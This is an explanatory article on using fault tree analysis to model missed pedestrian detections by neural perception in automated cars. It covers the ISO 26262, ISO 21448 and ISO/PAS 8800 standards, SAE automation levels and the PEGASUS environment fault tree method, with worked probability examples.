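# Fault tree analysis of machine-learning perception failures in automated driving

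## Fault trees, the two car safety standards and neural perception

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how a system can reach a particular unwanted outcome and how likely that outcome is. The analyst writes the outcome at the top of a diagram, lists its possible direct causes, does the same for each cause, and stops at causes for which there is data. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Boeing then applied it to civil aircraft, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) documented it for the US nuclear regulator in *Fault Tree Handbook*. Car makers use it for electronic brakes and steering.

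Automated cars detect pedestrians with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on labelled examples rather than from written rules. Such a network sometimes misses a pedestrian even when all the hardware works. Engineers who draw a fault tree for the car must decide where this failure belongs, and they must assign it a probability if they want to calculate one for the event at the top of the tree.

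### A small fault tree

In this example, the top event, meaning the failure that the fault tree analyzes, is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". Its frequency is measured per encounter, which is an occasion when a person is in the car's path and the car has to brake. The car has a camera and a radar, and either can detect the pedestrian without the other. All numbers in the example are invented.

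- The car does not brake for a pedestrian (OR gate)
  - The planning computer has frozen: 10⁻⁸
  - The brakes do not respond (AND gate)
    - The main brake circuit has failed: 10⁻⁵
    - The backup circuit has failed: 10⁻⁴
  - No report of the pedestrian reaches the planner (AND gate)
    - The radar channel misses the pedestrian: 10⁻²
    - The camera channel misses the pedestrian (OR gate)
      - The camera's electronics are dead: 10⁻⁶
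      - Glare defeats the neural detector (inhibit gate; condition: the sun is low ahead, 10⁻²)
        - The detector misses the pedestrian, given a low sun: 2 × 10⁻²

The lines that carry a probability and have nothing beneath them are the basic events. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. An inhibit gate has one input and passes the fault upwards only while a condition holds. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) illustrates why conditions matter with a chart of what can go wrong on a drive to the office, where the position of broken windscreen wipers depends on the weather.

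The arithmetic is short. Behind an AND gate the probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent. Behind an OR gate the exact rule for two independent events is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), and since the last term is tiny when both probabilities are small, analysts usually just add. The inhibit gate multiplies the detector's error rate under a low sun by the share of encounters with a low sun. So, from the bottom up:

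- camera channel: 10⁻⁶ + (10⁻² × 2 × 10⁻²) = 2.01 × 10⁻⁴
- both channels: 2.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 2.01 × 10⁻⁶
- brakes: 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹
- top event: 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.02 × 10⁻⁶

That is about one failure in 500,000 encounters.

The tree is useful even without the numbers because it identifies the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The four here are a frozen planning computer, the failure of both brake circuits, a dead camera combined with a radar miss, and a low sun that defeats the detector combined with a radar miss. The last accounts for 99% of the total, so making the brakes and the computer twice as reliable would barely reduce it.

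Multiplying the probabilities behind the AND gate is the step most likely to go wrong, because it is valid only if a camera miss doesn't make a radar miss more likely. A common cause, a single condition that makes several channels fail together, breaks this assumption, and a tree that omits one can look just as complete. For example, if ice covers both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, it adds 10⁻⁴ to the probability of the top event, about fifty times the contribution of everything else in the tree combined.

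Fault tree analysis has two conventions that come from its origin in machinery, and both are clear in NASA's handbook. First, analysts prefer events that either happen or don't. "Valve does not open" is easy to model, but NASA warns that a valve opening partially is hard to model because it can open to so many degrees. Many perception failures are also matters of degree, such as reporting a pedestrian half a second late or a metre too far to the left. Second, analysts develop the tree down to the level where failure data exist, such as the data manufacturers have for a capacitor.

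They usually state them as a rate in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Converting a rate to a probability requires a time. For a constant rate λ, the probability of failure within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. If the camera electronics above have a rate of 1,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the car tests them at the start of each one-hour trip, the probability that they have failed at any given encounter is at most about 10⁻⁶. The figure in the tree could have come from such a calculation, but the 2 × 10⁻² for the detector has no comparable basis.

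### From the sensor to the planner

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual chain of processing between an automated car's sensors and its brakes. The sensors, typically cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), deliver raw data. Perception software, most of it learned, turns the data into a world model, commonly a list of the road users around the car. The planning software uses that list to choose a path and a speed.

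Perception software commonly works in stages, though their order differs between designs. A neural detector takes one camera image or one lidar sweep and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold. Tracking links the remaining boxes from one moment to the next, estimates how fast each object moves, and often waits for several consistent detections before it accepts an object as real. Fusion merges the outputs of the channels, which are parallel perception paths, usually one per type of sensor. A box missing from a single image may do no harm because the next image comes within a fraction of a second, but a run of missing boxes can leave the planner with no record of a pedestrian until it is too late to stop.

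A misdetection, or false negative, occurs when a relevant object is present but the perception system does not report it in time for the car to react. A false detection, or false positive, is the opposite error, in which the world model contains an object that is not there (a ghost) and the car may brake for it. In a misclassification, the object is present but reported as the wrong class. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist, which matters because planners predict motion partly from class. They also list errors of state, such as an underestimated speed.

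Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the number of missed pedestrians but increases false detections. A fault tree whose top event is "does not brake" encourages the designer to lower the threshold, and only a separate tree for "brakes without cause" would show the resulting increase in unnecessary braking.

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when it works exactly as built. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from aviation, rail and car companies and public institutes, explains why. Ordinary software follows written instructions, but a learned component's behaviour is determined by data, and learning from data introduces three kinds of error. Approximation error arises because the family of functions that a network can represent may not contain the true relation between images and pedestrians,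 so even the best function in the family is somewhat wrong. Estimation or generalisation error arises because the training set is only a sample of what occurs on the road, so the function that fits the sample best is not the one that fits the road best. Optimisation error arises because the training procedure may settle on a function that is not the best even for the sample. Since none of these errors is hardware damage, a hardware self-test would pass, and every car in the fleet that uses the same network has the same weakness.

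The miss itself also involves little randomness, because in most designs a trained detector gives the same output whenever it gets exactly the same image. The variation comes from the images the car encounters. The probability of misdetection therefore depends on both the detector and the population of encounters, and it changes when that population changes, even if the detector stays the same.

At higher levels of the fault tree, however, a learned detector can look like ordinary software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that machine learning has its own kinds of faults, for instance in the training set or the network architecture, but no distinct way of failing, because its failures, like most software failures, are wrong outputs for given inputs. This is a fair argument about the structure of the tree, but it doesn't help in assigning a probability to the detector's failures,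 since ordinary software failures have no agreed probability either.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two standards govern this work in the car industry, both from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with harm from malfunctions. It dates from 2011 and adapts a general industrial standard, IEC 61508, to cars. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses both random hardware faults, in which parts physically fail at unpredictable times, and systematic faults, such as software bugs, which are in the design and therefore in every copy. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that companies address systematic failures through a rigorous development process, while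 random hardware failures must meet numerical limits that don't count systematic ones.

A hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, sets how rigorously engineers must address it, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the level from severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. In general, each step down on one of the scales lowers the ASIL by one letter, and below A ordinary quality management is enough. For example, if a fault disables automatic braking in city traffic and an engineer rates severity and exposure at the maximum, the hazard is ASIL C if most drivers would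 notice and brake (C2), but ASIL D if nobody is in a position to do so (C3). An ASIL is a grade of required care rather than a probability, although the upper grades also include numerical targets for random hardware faults.

ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that a car is safe if everything in it works as intended. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the cases where that assumption fails. Engineers usually call this subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), replaced a preliminary version from 2019, and ISO marked it for revision in October 2025. The 2022 edition applies to all levels of driving automation, whereas the 2019 version was written for driver assistance. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", a weakness of specification or performance that can cause harm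 even though nothing is broken. ISO (2022) lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes of such harm, and machine learning as a technology to which the problem particularly applies.

An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance made the sign look like a car. In the small tree above, the triggering condition is the low sun.

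ISO 21448 also uses other terms that resemble those of fault trees. It distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered, from a multiple-point one, which does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements. The first corresponds to a cut set in which one component's weakness is enough, and the second to a cut set in which several weaknesses have to coincide. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but justifies the separate standard on the grounds that they call for different measures. The division between the two standards is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and it is not a category mistake to put both kinds of cause under one top event.

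### What changes when the driver may look away

How much a misdetection matters depends on whether a human driver is also watching the road. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, defines the scale of automation levels that ISO 21448 also uses.

| Level | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road and reacts | Takes over if the system cannot go on | Operational design domain |
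|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operational design domain in the last column is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. If a manufacturer excludes snowfall, and the car reliably detects snowfall and hands over control or stops, the analyst can replace the event "the detector fails in snow" in the fault tree with the much rarer event "the car does not detect that it is snowing".

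At Levels 1 and 2 the driver watches the road, so the tree for a missed pedestrian has an extra AND gate, which requires both that the system misses the pedestrian and that the driver fails to brake. If an attentive driver fails to brake in one such case out of a hundred, the perception branch of the example falls from 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.01 × 10⁻⁸. A miss at these levels mostly leaves the driver no worse off than in an ordinary car, while a ghost detection that makes the car brake hard on a motorway creates a new danger. The extra gate reduces risk less in practice than in this calculation because drivers of such cars stop paying attention, which ISO lists as misuse that manufacturers must foresee.

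Level 3 removes the gate. A human remains as fallback, but in a narrower role. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that follows the SAE text (DDT stands for dynamic driving task), describes someone who is receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to evident failures in the vehicle. That covers problems the system can detect or the user can notice, such as a blocked sensor or the approaching end of the permitted stretch of road. When a misdetection leaves a pedestrian off the planner's list, however, the system sends no request, and the user, who may legitimately be reading, has no reason to look up. SAE's text accordingly counts crash avoidance among the system's own functions from Level 3 upwards. The hundredfold reduction that the attentive driver supplied now has to come from the perception system or from some other part of the car.

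### A number for the detector

Showing that the reduction has been achieved requires a figure for the detector, but a figure per hour does not suit it well. A detector does not wear out while the car drives along an empty road, and it can fail only when there is something to detect. Converting a figure per encounter into one per hour requires an assumption about traffic. With the same tree and the same detector, the example car's 2.02 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter comes to about 200 FIT at one encounter in ten hours of driving, and about 20,000 FIT at ten encounters an hour.

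One option is to treat the network as software, hold its developers to a strict process and assign it no failure rate, as companies do with other systematic faults. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) argues instead that learned components need quantitative requirements on top of the qualitative ones in ISO 26262. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) includes work that extends fault trees to functional insufficiencies, along with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial event forwards. A hardware part in such a tree has a failure rate per hour, but it is unclear what number to give a learned detector.

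## What the standards say about the failure of a learned component

Part 5 of ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for random hardware faults but excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it (ISO, 2018). The standard therefore limits the failure rate of the chip that runs a pedestrian detector, but not that of the detector itself.

### The hourly budget for hardware

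Part 5 gives engineers two ways to show that random hardware faults are rare enough, which Infineon, a German chip maker, describes as alternatives. They can calculate the combined rate of all hardware faults that would violate a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the car shall brake for pedestrians". ISO calls this rate the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures. Or they can assess each possible cause of a violation separately, which iTeh Standards' summary of Part 5, *ISO 26262-5:2018*, also lists. Fault trees are therefore common but not compulsory. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, practitioners often propose them for calculating the combined rate but interpret the method in very different ways.

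The targets depend on the ASIL. The rates below come from In Compliance Magazine and the percentages from Texas Instruments (2020).

| ASIL | Combined rate | Status of the rate | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | – | – | – |
| B | Below 100 FIT | Recommended | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | Below 100 FIT | Required | At least 97% | At least 80% |
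| D | Below 10 FIT | Required | At least 99% | At least 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal on their own, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism catches them. If the parts of an ASIL D system have a total failure rate of 500 FIT, at most 5 FIT may come from faults that lead directly to the hazard. The latent-fault metric limits faults that do no harm by themselves but could stay hidden until a second fault occurs.

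The limit of 10 FIT for an ASIL D system, or one failure in 100 million hours, covers the sensors, computer and brakes together. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a ready-made control unit rated at 3 FIT, which would leave 7 FIT for everything else. According to *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), most analyses under ISO 26262 concentrate on single faults and pairs of faults.

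In the small fault tree with invented numbers, the top event had a rate of about 200 FIT at one encounter per ten hours of driving. If the frozen computer, the failed brake circuits and the dead camera are all hardware faults, their cut sets contribute only about 2 FIT, well below the limit for ASIL D. The rest comes from the low sun, which the Part 5 budget does not count.

### Software and the argument from rigour

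Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software, contains no equivalent target. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring in-car networks, reports that ISO left one out because probabilistic methods have difficulty with systematic failures. According to Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the standard relies instead on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6, each graded by ASIL. For example, the standard makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy at levels A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

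Many of these methods assume hand-written code. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes does not apply to a neural network. A walk-through, in which colleagues review the code together, needs adapting because nobody can read a network's weights as they would read code. Fault injection still works, since a tester can break connections or change weights at random and observe the effect.

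Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of verification and testing methods still apply to a learned component. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged the results over the four ASILs. When a component has a specification but engineers cannot interpret its inner workings, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. When engineers can interpret the component but have no specification for it, about half of each still apply. A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods apply to it.

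These percentages count methods, not the errors those methods would have caught, so they are little help in estimating how often the detector fails. But they weaken the inference that rigorous work means low risk, which is Part 6's only substitute for a failure rate.

A partial specification helps with only some perception failures. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which software could use to discard impossible detections. This would remove some ghosts, but it wouldn't help with a misdetection, because there is no box whose height the software could check.

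### Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and the four areas

ISO 21448 covers the missed detections that remain when the hardware and code have no faults. Under clause 7 of ISO (2022), engineers identify potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, with separate headings for planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. They then estimate whether the system's response to those conditions is acceptable. They can work deductively from a collision back to its causes, as in a fault tree, or inductively from a known weakness, such as glare, to its effects. Either analysis can be qualitative or quantitative.

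*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker Qualcomm, shows how far the results of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can differ. Its example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer to switch the feature on. Under ISO 26262, the team rated the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which is too low for any ASIL. Under ISO 21448, they had to assess the residual risk because severity and controllability were both above zero, whatever the exposure. The team then drew a "cause tree" from the collision down to a latent learning problem. They only assumed that the risk was too high, so the example illustrates the procedure and is not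 evidence about a real car.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* lists as follows.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. Low sun belongs to Area 2 once engineers know that it makes their detector fail, and moves to Area 1 if they improve the detector enough. A pedestrian carrying a large mirror might be in Area 3 until a test or a crash reveals the problem.

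The difference between Areas 2 and 3 matters for fault trees because an analyst has to name a condition before giving it a probability. A tree built only from known triggering conditions leaves out Area 3 and understates the risk by an unknown amount. The analyst can add a basic event called "unknown triggering condition", but its probability will be a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

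### From acceptance criterion to validation target

The acceptance criterion defines how much risk may remain for the whole vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles that companies can use to set it. For instance, the system may have to be at least as safe as what it replaces, or its benefits may have to outweigh any new risks. Engineers then divide the criterion among classes of scenario and set a validation target for each, a test result that would show with stated confidence that the car meets the criterion.

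In an example of this step with invented numbers, a company accepts 10⁻⁷ pedestrian collisions per hour and allots a tenth of that, 10⁻⁸, to low sun. The car encounters a pedestrian under a low sun once in 1,000 hours, so it may fail in at most 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ of those encounters. The camera and radar in the small fault tree both miss the pedestrian in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them, which is twenty times the limit. The validation target might then be a number of low-sun encounters that the car has to pass without a miss.

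This calculation works through the fault tree in reverse, from the top event down to the detector. ISO 21448 suggests it for Level 3 and above. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), who describe the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, complain that the standard is vague about how to do it. They add that it does no more than mention the statistical methods they consider essential, such as simulating large numbers of randomly varied scenarios.

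### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles that supplements the two older standards. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component and link each one to requirements for the data. They look for gaps in the data set, test the component alone and inside the larger system, and monitor it after release. If they modify the component, they need a new approval before it goes back into operation. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend six methods for analysing an AI model, including fault trees.

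The paper also works through an example, a perception module that checks whether the car is still on a permitted road. The requirements include at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. The paper suggests an overall target of at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is 10⁻³ per kilometre, a thousand times the target. Many errors would be harmless, and the driver or another sensor would catch others, but the requirement is adequate only if at most one error in a thousand leads to an undesired event. The paper does not derive this factor and offers its requirements as a proof of concept.

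Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to convert the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates or similar requirements for the AI component. They argue that those two standards are not enough to do this for a Level 3 car. If they are right, none of the three documents provides the number for the learned detector, and each development team has to work out how to derive it.

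### The UN rules of 2026

Regulators have not settled on a method for analysing failures of learned components. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, the forum voted twice on identical texts. One vote was under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, and the other was under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, where the United States, Canada and China voted in favour. An official of the forum's working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the version under the 1958 agreement as number 185.

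Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product. UN News (2026) reports that they must also show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. The January draft required systems to perform at the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

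Under such rules, a manufacturer could include a fault tree in its safety case, and the approval authority would have to judge whether the numbers in the tree were believable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party planned to discuss guidance on suitable evidence in September 2026. ISO lists both ISO 26262 Part 5 and ISO 21448 as due for revision.

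### Whether an insufficiency is a fault

Engineers also disagree about how to classify a misdetection. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki treat it as a wrong output like any other software failure, so they think the failure analysis already in ISO 26262 applies. But at high ASILs they doubt that more or better training data can ever reduce the error rate enough, and they recommend redundancy, such as two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement between them reveals a possible failure.

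There is a good argument for ISO's decision to keep insufficiencies separate from faults. Under ISO 26262, developers resolve any error they identify. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and measure the distance to within one metre. Enough testing will always turn up violations. Developers can make them rarer but can't be certain they have removed them all, so a company that had to fix every miss before release would never release a detector.

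Werling and colleagues nevertheless want to unify much of the work, and their argument depends on whether a driver can correct the system's errors. A Level 2 lane-keeping system could steer the car out of its lane with more force than any driver can counter, which is an ASIL D hazard. A simple limit on the steering prevents this without any complex perception. A gentle drift out of the lane is easy for the driver to correct, so the system may fail in that way fairly often, perhaps once in 1,000 hours, and the company can confirm such a rate in field tests. The dangerous malfunction falls under ISO 26262 and the tolerable weakness under ISO 21448. At Level 3, no driver is there to correct the drift. The perception system then has to meet strict requirements both for hardware and software faults and for performance, and Werling and colleagues find that large parts of the work for the two are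 identical.

ISO's distinction between a fault and an insufficiency affects the structure of a fault tree less than it affects what the team does next. The team repairs a fault, but it estimates how often an insufficiency will recur. Werling and colleagues argue against separate frameworks at Level 3. Their logic is persuasive, but they support it with simplified examples and were presenting a combined framework of their own.

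### Reports from practice

Their paper is also a first-hand account of working with both standards. They describe duplicated work, extra effort to keep two sets of documents consistent, and possible gaps in responsibility where the standards meet. They could not work out how to validate the safety concept required by ISO 26262 with that standard's measures alone when the sensors are noisy. Abbaspour and colleagues report a persistent belief that a component without an ASIL needs no analysis under ISO 21448 either. Neither paper includes a survey, so it is hard to tell how common these experiences are.

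The systematic review by Patel, Jung and Khatun is broader, but it counts only publications. They started with 1,014 search results and kept 51 papers, published between 2018 and 2023, after removing duplicates and screening for relevance and quality. These papers show what researchers propose, which may be quite different from what car companies do. Patel, Jung and Khatun recommend future research on topics including what uncertainty in machine-learning perception implies for analysis under ISO 21448.

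## Fault trees in which weather and light are events

In a classical fault tree, every cause is a fault inside the system. Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* that this no longer works for automated cars, because any condition around the car could trigger a fault or pass one on. ISO 21448 tells engineers to look for such conditions. But Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that the standard gives no concrete method for finding weaknesses in a system's architecture, so researchers devised their own methods.

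### A tree for valet parking

*Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* (Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, 2019) uses a fault tree to derive requirements for automated valet parking. The driver gets out and hands the car over at a terminal, and the car parks itself with help from the garage's sensors and control system. Pedestrians and ordinary cars use the same garage.

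One of the nine safety goals was to prevent collisions with people, which the team rated ASIL C. The top event, a violation of this goal, occurs if sensing, planning or acting fails. The sensing branch splits into errors about an object's existence, class and state (position, size and speed). The planning branch runs from choosing a destination to calculating a trajectory, and the acting branch covers steering, shifting, accelerating and braking. Schönemann and colleagues then turned each failure into a requirement that it not happen.

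Some of these requirements are precise. In a lane 2.75 metres wide, a car 2.5 metres wide has 12.5 centimetres to spare on each side. This margin is split equally between errors in the car's own position and errors in the object's position, so each may be at most 6.25 centimetres. The sensors must also have a range of at least 27.5 metres, based on a head-on encounter at 30 km/h in which the automated car starts to brake after 0.5 seconds and the human driver after 1.7 seconds.

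For missed objects, Schönemann and colleagues require only that the rates of misdetections and false detections depend on the ASIL. Neither they nor ISO 26262 give a rate for ASIL C. Weather and light appear in a single requirement, that the system detect objects in all environmental conditions possible in the parking area. This limited coverage matters less in a garage than it would on a motorway, but a learned detector will still eventually violate the requirement, and the tree does not help estimate how often.

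Schönemann (2019), in *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, presents the method as a reusable pattern, with deriving test cases from the requirements as the next step. He notes that it only suits safety goals that follow the sequence of sensing, planning and acting, which excludes goals such as secure communication between the car and the garage.

### The environment fault tree

Kramer and colleagues included conditions such as weather and light in the fault tree. They worked in PEGASUS, a German project on how to show that a Level 3 car is safe enough to release. According to Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function*, PEGASUS ran from January 2016 to June 2019 and had 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen. The project's shared example was the Highway Chauffeur, a conceptual system for German motorways at up to 130 km/h.

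Records of dangerous traffic were not enough to find the hazards of an automated driving system. Reflections from a crash barrier, for example, can make a radar report an object that isn't there, and no human driver has crashed for that reason. In *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on the project, Speh, Brade and colleagues write more generally that a weakness in the automated system can turn a harmless situation into a critical one, so measuring how critical situations are cannot identify these risks in advance without knowledge of how the particular system behaves.

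The procedure therefore starts with a diagram of the system's components and the signals between them. Experts then search for hazards with keywords, a technique from the chemical industry. They take each combination of a basic scenario and a basic manoeuvre, such as following a car or changing lane, and ask what happens if the manoeuvre comes "too late", "too early" or not at all. For example, braking too late behind a slower car can lead to a rear-end collision, which becomes a top event. These results don't depend on how the system works inside, so developers can reuse them for other systems with the same operational design domain.

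Next, the experts apply the keywords to the input, computation and output of every component. If the detector's output is "non-existent", they trace the effect up to the car's behaviour and note which environmental conditions could cause the missing output. They also rate how well a human driver would cope with each condition. If a human would probably struggle too, the team can argue that automation has not created a new risk.

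The analyst then draws the tree, adding a node below the top event for every deviation of an internal signal from its correct value. For example, a missing brake command might come from an object list that lacks the car ahead. Each deviation can result from a hardware fault, a design fault, a faulty specification or an input that was already wrong. In the last case, the analyst moves one component back towards the sensors and repeats the analysis. If a weakness causes harm only under certain conditions, the analyst connects it to those conditions with an inhibit gate. At the sensors, the analyst uses their physical characteristics to identify the remaining conditions, such as raindrops and glare for a camera, metal surfaces for a radar, and objects that reflect light poorly for a lidar.

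Kramer and colleagues then reduce the tree to the environmental conditions and the gates that connect them, which removes the branches for hardware faults. They look for common causes and order the conditions in time, since some are dangerous only in a particular sequence. They treat each minimal cut set of the reduced tree as a sub-scenario that testers can reproduce.

In one scenario found for the Highway Chauffeur, the car is driving in fog, which impairs the lidar, and enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs the cameras. A much slower car then moves into its path from the left, outside the front radar's field of view. A reduced tree for this scenario might look as follows, with the radar's blind spot taken as given.

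- The car does not react to a slower car cutting in from the left (AND gate)
  - The lidar misses the slower car (inhibit gate; condition: fog)
  - The cameras miss the slower car (inhibit gate; condition: the light at the tunnel entrance)

### From the tree to a number

Each condition needs two probabilities. The exposure, e, is the probability that the condition occurs in an hour of driving. It should come from representative data or, if there are none, from a cautious estimate. The conditional error rate, μ, is the probability that the error passes up the tree when the condition is present. If μ is unknown, Kramer and colleagues set it to 1. The low-sun gate in the small fault tree also used an exposure and a conditional error rate.

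To get an upper bound on the probability of a hazard H in a scenario Z, the analyst multiplies e by μ for each condition, multiplies the results within each cut set, adds up the cut sets, and multiplies the sum by the probability of the scenario:

P(H and Z) ≤ P(Z) × Σ (over cut sets) Π (over conditions in the set) e × μ

The fog-and-tunnel scenario has one cut set with two conditions. The values below are invented, and P(Z) is set to 1, which assumes that a slower car always cuts in.

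| | Exposure e | Error rate μ | e × μ | e × μ if μ is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (lidar) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 0.01 |
| Tunnel entrance (cameras) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 |
| Product | | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Setting both error rates to 1 removes the sensors from the calculation. The result, 5 × 10⁻⁵, is 200 times higher and looks suitably pessimistic, but it is only the probability that fog and a tunnel coincide by chance.

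Kramer and colleagues assign the bound to one of four classes, with boundaries at 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per hour. The class and the severity of the hazard together determine how much the developers must do to reduce the risk. Kramer and colleagues leave out controllability, since the people in an automated car can do little to prevent a crash. To reduce the risk, the developers can add redundancy, exclude the scenario from the operational design domain or make the car drive more cautiously. Better road infrastructure would also help, but only in the long run.

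The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a regulator demands that the hazard fall into the rarest class, which means at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The analyst divides this limit, p_max, equally among the n cut sets and solves for the error rates:

product of the μ in a cut set ≤ p_max / (n × P(Z) × product of the e in that set)

In the example, the product of the two error rates can be at most 10⁻⁷ / (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 2 × 10⁻³. The product of the invented rates is 5 × 10⁻³, which is too high by a factor of 2.5. Reducing the lidar's rate in fog from 0.1 to 0.04 would be enough, as would reducing the cameras' rate from 0.05 to 0.02. The formula doesn't determine which rate to reduce, so the developers have to choose. Dividing the limit equally between cut sets can also make it stricter than necessary. If a second cut set is so rare that it uses hardly any of its half, the first is still restricted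 to the other half.

### Conditions that occur together

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets can overstate the probability of the top event but not understate it, so the sum is still an upper bound. Multiplying the probabilities of events within a cut set assumes that the events are independent, as at any AND gate. If they are not, the product can be too low to serve as an upper bound.

Fog and tunnels could well occur together in the mountains. If there is fog at 5% of tunnel entrances rather than 1%, the example's result rises fivefold, to 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. Fog also impairs cameras. If the cameras miss the slower car at half of all foggy tunnel entrances, rather than at the 5% typical of tunnel entrances overall, the result rises another tenfold, to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, which is fifty times the original figure. Without any assumption about dependence, the only upper limit on how often the two errors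 coincide is the frequency of the rarer one, 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times the original figure. Setting μ to 1 doesn't solve the problem either, because the product of the exposures can still be too low.

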